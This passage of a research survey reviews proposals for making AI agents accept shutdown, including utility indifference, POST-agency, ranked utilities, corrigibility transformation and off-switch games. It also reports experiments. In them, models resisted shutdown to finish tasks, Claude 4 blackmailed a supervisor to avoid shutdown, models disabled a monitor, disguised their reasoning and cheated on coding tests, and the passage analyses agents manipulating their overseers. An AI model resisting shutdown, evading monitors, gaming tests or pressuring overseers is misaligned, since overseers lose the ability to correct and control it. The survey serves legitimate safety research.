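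If the catastrophe harms only people, L is 0 for an agent indifferent to them. The agent still learns from the request that somebody is likely to press the switch. If its estimate of the probability of a press rises from 20% to 90%, the value of leaving the switch alone falls from 8 to 1, while disabling it is still worth 9. The request therefore gives this agent a stronger reason to disable the switch, even though the same request would stop an agent that cared about people.

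Thorstad accepts that the argument doesn't work for agents largely unconcerned with people, but he wants anyone who assumes such agents to defend the assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. The demand is fair and weakens the theorem as an argument that catastrophe is likely. It is less reassuring to a designer, because nobody knows how to measure L in a trained system. An agent may also care about people but think they are mistaken. If a request raises its estimate of the probability of catastrophe only to 1%, L has to be above 900, and a superintelligent agent would often have reason to trust its own estimate over the operator's.

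The off-switch game, covered in the next section, builds on the idea that a request carries information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of such games. Other researchers have looked for preferences that would keep an agent from resisting shutdown even if it did not care about people.

### Compensating the agent

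Stuart Armstrong's proposal, now called utility indifference, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that shutting down is always as good as continuing to run. In the switch example, the agent would receive 10 when someone turned it off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 10 no matter how likely someone is to press it, and disabling it is still worth 9. The term has to change with the value of continuing to run. If running became worth only 5 and the agent still received 10 for being shut down, it would prefer to have the switch pressed. The agent's ranking of shutdown therefore depends on what else it could do, which violates Thornley's condition 1.

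An agent indifferent to shutdown has no reason to attack or protect its off switch. It would use the switch's wiring for something else to gain an extra 0.01, because it doesn't value a working switch more than a broken one. Thornley notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways these agents fail to be shutdownable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adds that indifference doesn't make an agent honest or ensure that the agents it builds will accept shutdown.

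*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists several other proposals. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson would give the agent the goal of shutting itself down, and have it do useful work as a means to that end. The agent might find that frightening people into pressing the shutdown button is quicker than doing the work. Wängberg and colleagues mention making the agent believe that shutdown is impossible, but a superintelligent agent would probably discover the truth. Dalrymple suggests a utility function that assigns no value to anything after a deadline, though the agent would still have the usual reasons to resist shutdown before then.

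### Preferences only between lives of equal length

Thornley's own solution, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), is to give up completeness by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions. The fact-finder would prefer five facts to four whether its life was short or long, but would have no preference between any short life and any long one. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

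Suppose an agent scores 10 if its operators shut it down early and 20 if they shut it down late, with an even chance of each. It could give up 1 point to raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. Its expected score would rise from 15 to 18, so an ordinary maximizer would make the trade. Thornley's agent compares 9 with 10 for an early shutdown and 19 with 20 for a late one. The trade lowers its score in both cases, so it declines.

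Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, propose two scores for measuring how close an agent comes to this ideal:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × C(l)/C*(l)

P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. C(l) is the average number of coins it collects in lives of that length, and C*(l) is the most any policy could collect in them. Both sums run over the available lengths. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length, because a random choice counts as a lack of preference.

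In one example, an agent moves on a grid for two steps, long enough to collect one coin. Pressing a button gives it three more steps, long enough to collect a second.

| Policy | Average coins | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always press | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Press half the time | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

To train agents towards the bottom row, Cullen and colleagues had them play each grid 32 times. The normal reward for a run was the coins the agent collected divided by the most it could have collected at the length it chose. They multiplied the reward in run i by λ^(n − (i − 1)/k), where n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.8 and two lengths available, an agent that has pressed the button in three of its first four runs gets 0.8 times the normal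 reward if it presses again and 1.25 times if it doesn't. All the runs look the same to the agent, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to learn to choose at random.

On new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Agents trained on ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness, although they had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from learning its training grids too closely. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time, which is still some way from an even split.

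A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After similar training, both chose long and short options almost equally often. The researchers then offered them gambles like the one above, in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. Training lowered the average probability of choosing the delay from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The models had trained only on choices whose results were certain, so they had generalized to a new kind of problem, though an agent that satisfied Thornley's condition would never choose the delay in these gambles.

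His condition also has a gap. When delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, the trained Qwen model favoured delaying it, as the theory predicts. An agent with these preferences would, like Armstrong's, take the switch apart for an extra 0.01. According to a comment on the online version, the preferences don't by themselves stop an agent from creating other agents that resist shutdown, though the agent wouldn't give anything up to hide them.

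Thorstad objects that this makes the agent safer but reduces its performance. If the longer life offered 100 coins instead of two, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 100, while a neutral one would average 50.5. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent loses at most half the coins, but with ten it could lose up to nine-tenths. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases they would rather have kept the money. That person ignores the fact that paying the tax makes jail less likely.

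Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the average number of coins would be closer to what people mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximized it would have to prefer the longer life, and such agents are liable to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a neutral agent can be useful in the ordinary sense because it behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down, though nobody has yet tested this.

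The answer is a good one when the operators decide how long the agent runs, because they don't want an agent that postpones its shutdown whenever it would benefit. It is weaker if accidents also count as endings. A delivery drone that treated a crash as a short life would give up nothing to avoid one. The designer could reply that only the shutdown button ends a life, so a crashed drone has a long and unsuccessful one. A bigger problem is that the perfectly neutral agent in the grid still postpones its shutdown half the time. The proposal's safety depends on the further claim that agents trained in this way will not give anything up to resist shutdown, and so far the evidence for this comes from two small models that still sometimes did.

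### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi first proves that a single reward can't guarantee his version of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment. It fails in environments where switching off earns nothing, some catastrophes earn a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to a high constant. He then gives the agent five separate utilities, in this order of priority: deferring to the person at the switch, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

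His main theorem concerns a single round in which the agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five utilities. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough to exclude all but fairly small irreversible effects. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting at once scores −1, so acting at once lowers the weighted sum by 2 × 34 = 68. Waiting already earns the top score for keeping the switch working, so acting at once can't gain anything there. Its other gains are at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task, or 67 in all, so the agent always waits.

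Large penalties usually can't enforce a strict priority, because an agent may accept a small risk of incurring them. They can here, because the agent itself decides whether it waits, so it faces no such risk. Irreversible effects are a matter of degree, and the designer has to put a larger weight on them to exclude smaller ones.

The utilities also have to be right, though the theorem still limits the chance of failure if the agent learns them from data. With the weights above, a combined error of 0.01 in learning and planning allows a failure probability of up to 11% if irreversible effects of 0.1 or more are ruled out. This bound requires the learned total utility to be nearly right for every possible history, and a superintelligent agent is likely to find histories that nobody has checked. Nayebi extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that copy themselves. He also proves that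 no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever violate the guarantee.

The agent in the theorem does nothing without a person's decision, and it loses points for switching itself off even if it notices a disaster coming. Obedience doesn't guarantee good results, since an agent can defer perfectly to a foolish operator. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. His design secures both only if the person reliably turns the agent off whenever the available evidence favours doing so.

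### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects to Thornley's proposal that an agent which ignores the probabilities of different lengths may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Hudson's alternative rewrites almost any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it, including shutdown:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse. With each action, it also says whether it will accept or refuse any change that people request.
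2. Predict the long-run return from each action under the original goal, assuming that the agent refuses. Pay the agent this amount immediately, whether it refuses or not.
3. Add a small bonus δ for accepting.

The agent cares only about its reward for the present step. With a 20% chance of a press in each step, the switch example looks like this:

| Choice in this step | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
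|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept | 8.2 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the switch, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

Because the agent can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to use a step to disable the switch. The bonus then makes it accept. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, up to the first request, the agent does as well by the original goal as before. The result requires that the original goal place no value on the agent keeping that goal, and that the world respond the same way to agents that take the same action but have different goals.

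The method is safe only if people build a working refusal option into the agent, the agent never comes to care about more than the present step, and the predictions are accurate. An action that prevents requests without reducing the agent's reward earns as much as one that doesn't prevent them, so interfering with the channel must always reduce it. The agent also plans as though nobody will ever interrupt it, so a drone that expects its operators to shut it down at noon would still take off at 11:59. Hudson extends the method to agents that create other agents, but only by assuming a known list of the actions that create incorrigible ones.

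In one grid test, shutdown signals could come through an official channel or an unofficial one, and the agent could press a button to disable either. Agents trained on the transformed goal usually disabled only the unofficial channel and accepted shutdown through the official one, while agents trained in other ways almost never did this. In another test, agents earned reward for picking fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. There, training with large rewards for accepting the change worked about as well as the transformed goal. Hudson also tried describing the new goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When told only to pass the tests and that they could disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of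 the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost nothing. Although this made the models easier to stop, they still cheated on the tests 92% of the time. The results show that models can follow such a goal when a prompt describes it, but instilling the goal by training is much harder.

### How current models respond to shutdown

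Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose study Thorstad describes, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

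An explicit instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the model was also told to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

At Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same set-up in 2025. When they told three models to let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A drive to survive should have made them resist more. The models had probably been trying to finish their assigned task under instructions that didn't make clear which request took priority.

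Thorstad also describes an experiment with Claude 4 in which the model's behavior is harder to attribute to confusion about instructions. The model read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to the prevention in Thornley's theorem, because the model tried to influence the person who controlled the shutdown.

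Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on programming tasks and observed what a model did next. The requests ranged from a plain order to stop to a notice that the token budget was nearly exhausted. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from their operator. Across 63,000 trials, the seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

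The researchers also ran trials without the signature check, and others in which they planted shutdown requests in files that the model read during its work. A model should ignore such planted requests, since anyone might have written them. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
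| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models can't check who is asking, those that stop most readily for their operator tend to stop for strangers too. A high rate of non-compliance in that condition may be sensible suspicion. Fable 5's rate fell from 23% to 0% with a signature check, which fits this reading. But the check may not explain the whole drop, because the instructions that came with it also told the models exactly how to stop, and clear instructions were enough to end the resistance in the DeepMind study.

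Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures to comply, since 61% of those in the developers' sessions came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi responded to a warning about its budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models stopped most often when told that the team had cancelled the task, which again suggests that they resisted more to finish their work than to keep running. The motive may matter little to an operator, since Omohundro's chess robot would also resist being unplugged, purely for the sake of playing chess.

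These trials mostly test the first part of Thornley's definition, whether an agent stops when told to. Biyani and colleagues inserted each request without warning, so the models had no chance to prevent it.

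## Deference from uncertainty about what humans want

The proposals so far try to give an agent preferences that keep it from resisting shutdown. Another approach is to give it a reason to want correction. If an agent is trying to do what people want but isn't sure what that is, it learns something useful when someone tries to switch it off.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game between a human and a machine. The game resembles a Markov decision process, except that both players act. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both actions and a fixed parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values and has to learn more from what the human does. Later writers call this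 an assistance game.

The machine aims to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them as its own. If someone makes coffee every morning, the machine should aim for that person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach. In one example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two paperclips. After seeing that choice, a machine with no prior idea of θ would infer that it was between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead gave up 0.04 by making one of each to show that both matter, the machine could respond with 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2. Older methods for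 inferring a reward from behaviour rest on the assumption that people simply do the task as well as they can, so they don't account for this kind of teaching.

To play optimally, the machine only has to track the current state and its beliefs about θ. This makes assistance games much easier to solve than most games in which players have private information, though they are still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor, which made larger games solvable. In those games, the human taught and the machine interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

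### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied this approach to a single decision. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the human, and it can

1. act at once, bypassing the human,
2. defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the machine off, or
3. switch itself off, which is worth 0.

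Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the human, who knows which. The machine gives the good case a probability of 0.6. Its options are then worth

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to a faultless human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human will allow the action only if it is good. In general, deferring to a faultless human beats the machine's next-best option by

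Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is the benefit the machine would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 6 and 8, so the gain is 6. The gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The agent in the earlier switch example had no such reason to leave its switch alone, because it treated a press as bad luck with a fixed probability. If the human's choice had nothing to do with U, deferring would amount to choosing at random between acting and switching off, which can't be better than both. If the human tossed a coin, for example, deferring would be worth −1.

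Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This stays above 0 until e reaches about 0.43, so a machine this unsure would defer even to someone who is wrong 40% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the human wrongly blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 3.4. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

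Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. A correction is when the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. The second is the loss the machine would expect from corrections if they were random.

### How confidence erodes deference

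Now suppose the machine gives the good case a probability of 0.95. Acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the machine bypasses the human once e passes about 0.095. Greater confidence lowers this limit further:

| Probability of the good case | Gain from deferring to a faultless human | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 9.5% |
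| 0.99 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The machine tolerates the most human error, 50%, when it gives the action a 2/3 probability of being good and acting is worth exactly as much as switching off. As its confidence rises above 2/3, it tolerates less error. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring, and any chance of human error makes it act alone.

Learning from the human can have the same effect. Suppose the machine starts out 60% sure that a certain kind of action is good, proposes such actions repeatedly, and knows that the human errs 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. After one approval it is 93% sure. It still defers, because deferring is worthwhile as long as the human's error rate is below about 13%. After a second approval it is 99% sure, the threshold falls below 2%, and it stops asking. Even if the human now objected, the machine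 would be 93% sure and would expect acting to be worth about 7.9.

If the machine's model of the human is correct, it is right to go ahead despite the human's objection, which is probably a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But this machine would also ignore the switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when people need the switch most.

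The machine may also have evidence besides the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its switch, consult that evidence and decide for itself. Arbital calls a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A superintelligent agent might learn most of what it needs from what people have already written and done, and then have little to gain by asking.

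Designers could try to keep the machine permanently unsure, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when more actions were available.

### If the machine also wants something else

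The off-switch game assumes that the machine values exactly what the human values. If acting also gives the machine a private benefit b, and the human never errs, then deferring and acting have different results only in the bad case, where acting is worth b − 20 to the machine. The machine therefore bypasses the human only if b is above 20, so some misalignment does no damage. Human error lowers this threshold. If the machine is 95% sure and the human errs 5% of the time, a private benefit of just over 5 is enough to make it bypass the human.

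The game also doesn't explain how to build a machine with the right objective. The late o3 checkpoints suggest that training can produce a model that tries to satisfy its grader, and such a model would be indifferent between getting approval honestly and getting it by deception. Even a machine whose only objective was to satisfy human preferences might try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

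### If the machine misjudges the human

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, she refuses bookings worth less than zero, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But her answer could mislead Rob, since he might mishear her or she might be lying, perhaps even to herself. If this happens with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob books without asking once ε passes about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob won't ask if he is confident enough that the booking is good for Alice.

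Rob would never do worse by hearing Alice's answer if it could then decide for itself. But at ε = 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said, so an incentive to learn what people think is not enough to make a machine defer to them.

One could reply that Rob shouldn't defer to an unreliable answer, and Neth agrees, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers didn't have to write down the correct reward function, and correct initial beliefs about human preferences are presumably just as hard to write down.

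This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose an action is usually worth 10 but could be worth −10,000. If the machine gives the disaster a probability of one in a thousand, it will defer to a human who errs almost half the time. If it thinks the probability is one in a million, it will defer only if the human errs less than about 0.1% of the time. High stakes therefore favour deference only if the machine thinks the disaster is likely enough.

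Neth also questions whether advanced agents will always value information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, but only if the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that knows it is a physical machine also has reason to doubt that it will update correctly, since its reasoning could be faulty and exact updating is in general too hard to compute. Neth shows that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. But a small doubt should lead the agent to refuse only information that is worth very little, so this problem seems less serious than misleading answers.

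The machine can also be wrong about how often people err. Suppose it is 95% sure its action is good and serves a human who errs 1% of the time. Deferring is worth about 9.4, but if the machine believes the error rate is 20%, it values deferring at only 7.4 and acts alone, which it values at 8.5. It can't learn the true error rate just by watching people, because behaviour alone doesn't separate preferences from mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics, though someone still has to supply them.

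In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) treat the human's stated preferences as messages from which the machine learns a utility function. They prove that if the human is boundedly rational, the machine will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about that function. A standard neural network that produces one best guess of the human's utility doesn't meet this condition.

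Their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, identifies a reason a machine might overestimate human error. Developers usually ask people to choose the better of two answers without letting them say they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may choose one today and the other tomorrow, which looks irrational.

Suppose a person never makes mistakes but can't rank the options in 40% of the questions, and picks at random in those cases. If the machine asks every question twice, the person's two answers will differ 20% of the time. A machine that assumed there was always a right answer, and that errors were equally likely on every question, would infer an error rate of about 11%. A machine that is 95% sure would then not defer, even though the person has made no mistakes. The paper's remedy is to let the machine's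 model of the human include incomplete preferences.

### If the machine knows more than the human

The human in the off-switch game knows whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each player have private information, but keep the shared payoff, the rational human and the assumption that asking costs nothing. In their main example, a machine has some code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows which version of the operating system the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

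| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the human agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is 1.

The players do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer that the code is modern when asked, and allows it only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Under the best strategy, the machine therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, even though both have the same payoffs.

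If the machine could tell the human which code it had, it could always defer, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can communicate everything it has observed. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. A superintelligent agent would probably be closer to knowing everything the human knows, and would have too much relevant knowledge to pass on.

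Giving the human a little more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the machine always asks when the human knows only the first digit. When the human knows the full version number, the machine runs one type of code without asking. The players can now avoid the single worst combination of code and version while running the code in every other case, but only if the machine asks only about the other type of code. Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which letting the machine send one extra message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

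Even a machine that bypasses people only when this raises their own payoff is a concern, Garber and colleagues argue, because the payoff function may leave out part of what people want. For example, the goal "never lose the ability to be corrected" is hard to express with ordinary rewards. Garber and colleagues don't know how often cases like their examples arise in practice.

Private information can also give a machine a reason to keep people uninformed. If the human doesn't draw conclusions from the fact that the machine has asked, extra information can lead to worse decisions. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even if the human also plays optimally.

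### Attempts to make deference practical

Asking takes people's time. A machine that is 95% sure gains 1 by deferring to a faultless human, so it won't ask if the penalty for asking is greater than 1. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds such penalties to a game with many steps. At each step, an existing agent with a fixed policy proposes an action. A control layer on the machine's side decides whether to play the action or ask about it, while the human decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The action goes ahead unless the layer asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can replace the action or shut the agent down.

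Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that, under two conditions, if the machine gains by switching from asking to playing in one state, the human doesn't lose. The first condition is that the game is a Markov potential game, meaning there is a function Φ such that, whenever either player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's value is then Φ + W, where W depends only on the machine's policy. The second condition, which they call the ask-burden assumption, is that W doesn't fall when the machine stops asking. If the machine gains by playing, Φ rises, and since W doesn't fall, the human's value can't fall either.

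The easiest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the players the same reward, but then the theorem shows only that whatever benefits one benefits the other. Overman and Bayati therefore also consider players whose rewards differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step. The human may then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 40 when κ is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

In their experiments, the shared reward penalizes unsafe actions, questions and oversight. They proved that if the players can avoid all unsafe actions, the safe pair of policies with the lowest penalty for oversight is an equilibrium among safe policies. The designer has to know which actions are unsafe.

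The researchers first tried this in a small grid world. The agent had learned a route before they added lava, and the route now crossed it in three places. The simulated human didn't know the way to the goal and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After 2,500 rounds of training, violations had fallen from about 15% to zero, and the players eventually intervened on about 28% of steps.

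The main test used 144 scenarios based on ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, the assistant must give guests access to a smart lock without clear instructions on which guests to admit or for how long. Overman and Bayati fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen language model with about 30 billion parameters. One decided when to ask, and the other played the human and decided when to oversee. The models learned to coordinate at risky steps and mostly avoid intervening elsewhere, which reduced safety violations. The average reward on test scenarios settled at about 8.4 over ten runs.

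This is good evidence that two models can learn when oversight is worthwhile, but the experiment didn't involve human overseers. The researchers also specified the probability and severity of harm at each risky step, which real overseers often wouldn't know. And under this design, people can't stop an agent that doesn't ask.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) scaled up assistance games with AssistanceZero, a system that helps a person build in the video game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person has in mind. It plans ahead using a neural network that predicts the person's actions and rewards. In a study with human participants, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. So assistance games are no longer limited to toy problems, although listing the possible goals is much easier for buildings than for human values in general.

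### Agents with settled goals

A machine has no reason to defer if it expects to gain nothing from human intervention, either by learning about its goal or by having its mistakes corrected. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls such an agent settled. Suppose a settled agent would achieve X if nobody interfered, people intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces what it achieves by L on average. It then expects to achieve X − vL, so it benefits from a lower v whatever its goal is, as long as the goal takes time and interventions tend to set it back. An agent that is certain of its goal but expects to make mistakes isn't settled, because it still benefits from overseers who catch them.

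A settled agent might still comply. It could also make itself indispensable, influence its overseers or remove their power to intervene. Clark compares each of these with compliance using

net gain = q × Δ − c − p × (d′ − d)

The expected loss under compliance is d = vL, q is the chance that an attempt to influence the overseers succeeds, Δ is how much of the loss the agent would then recover, and c is what it loses by trying. With probability p, the attempt provokes an intervention, and the agent loses d′ instead of d. Suppose d is 5, c is 0.5, and the attempt has a 50% chance of recovering 4. If d′ is 60 and the chance of an intervention is 2%, the net gain from trying is 2 − 0.5 − 0.02 × 55 = 0.4, so the agent tries. If that chance is 5%, the net gain is −1.25, so the agent complies.

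Clark argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare leaves this incentive in place. An agent with that goal wouldn't kill the people it wants to benefit, but it might manipulate the few who oversee it. If 100 people oversee an agent that serves 8 billion, their welfare is about one part in 80 million of the total, so harm to them would hardly count. The argument fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if it counts living under an unaccountable power as a harm to everyone. It also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

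In *The Veto Variable*, Clark describes the prevalence of settled agents as contested, and notes that nobody has tested whether real systems expect so little help with their own mistakes. The off-switch calculations suggest that an agent could become settled by learning people's preferences well, because it would have less and less to gain by asking. But people change their minds, and new situations raise questions that nobody has answered. An agent that tracked its uncertainty accurately would keep deferring on those new questions, even after it had stopped deferring on familiar ones.

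## Setting incentives for an agent whose goals and abilities are hidden

In an assistance game, the machine's goal is already to satisfy people's preferences. Employers rarely have that advantage. They hire people with aims of their own and can't watch them all day, but still get useful work from them by choosing what to pay for. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who has different interests and who knows or does things the principal can't observe.

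Suppose a worker is willing to make the effort a job requires for a payment of 1. The firm, which is the principal, catches a quarter of shirkers and refuses to pay them. At a wage of w, working is worth w − 1 to the worker and shirking is worth 0.75w on average, so the worker shirks if the wage is below 4. The extra 3 is an agency rent, the amount the conflict of interest costs the firm. A firm that caught every shirker would have to pay only 1.

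Mechanism design is the study of how to choose a mechanism, which is a set of rules, announced in advance, that turns agents' reports and actions into rewards or permissions. For example, in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. The auctioneer therefore learns from the bids how much each bidder values the item.

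Economists are drawn to the problem of controlling AI because it involves setting incentives for an agent whose goals and abilities are hidden. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out that an auctioneer can raise revenue without understanding how bidders' brains produce their choices, and they hope to shape the behaviour of AI systems in the same way. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have the tools to study AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, because such agents combine hidden information with conflicting interests. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that safety methods designed for strategic agents may keep working as the agents become more capable.

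### Contracts with gaps

A contract that specified the right action in every possible situation would remove much of the difficulty. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls this a complete contingent contract. Real contracts leave most situations out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to misspecified reward functions, which also leave out part of what people value.

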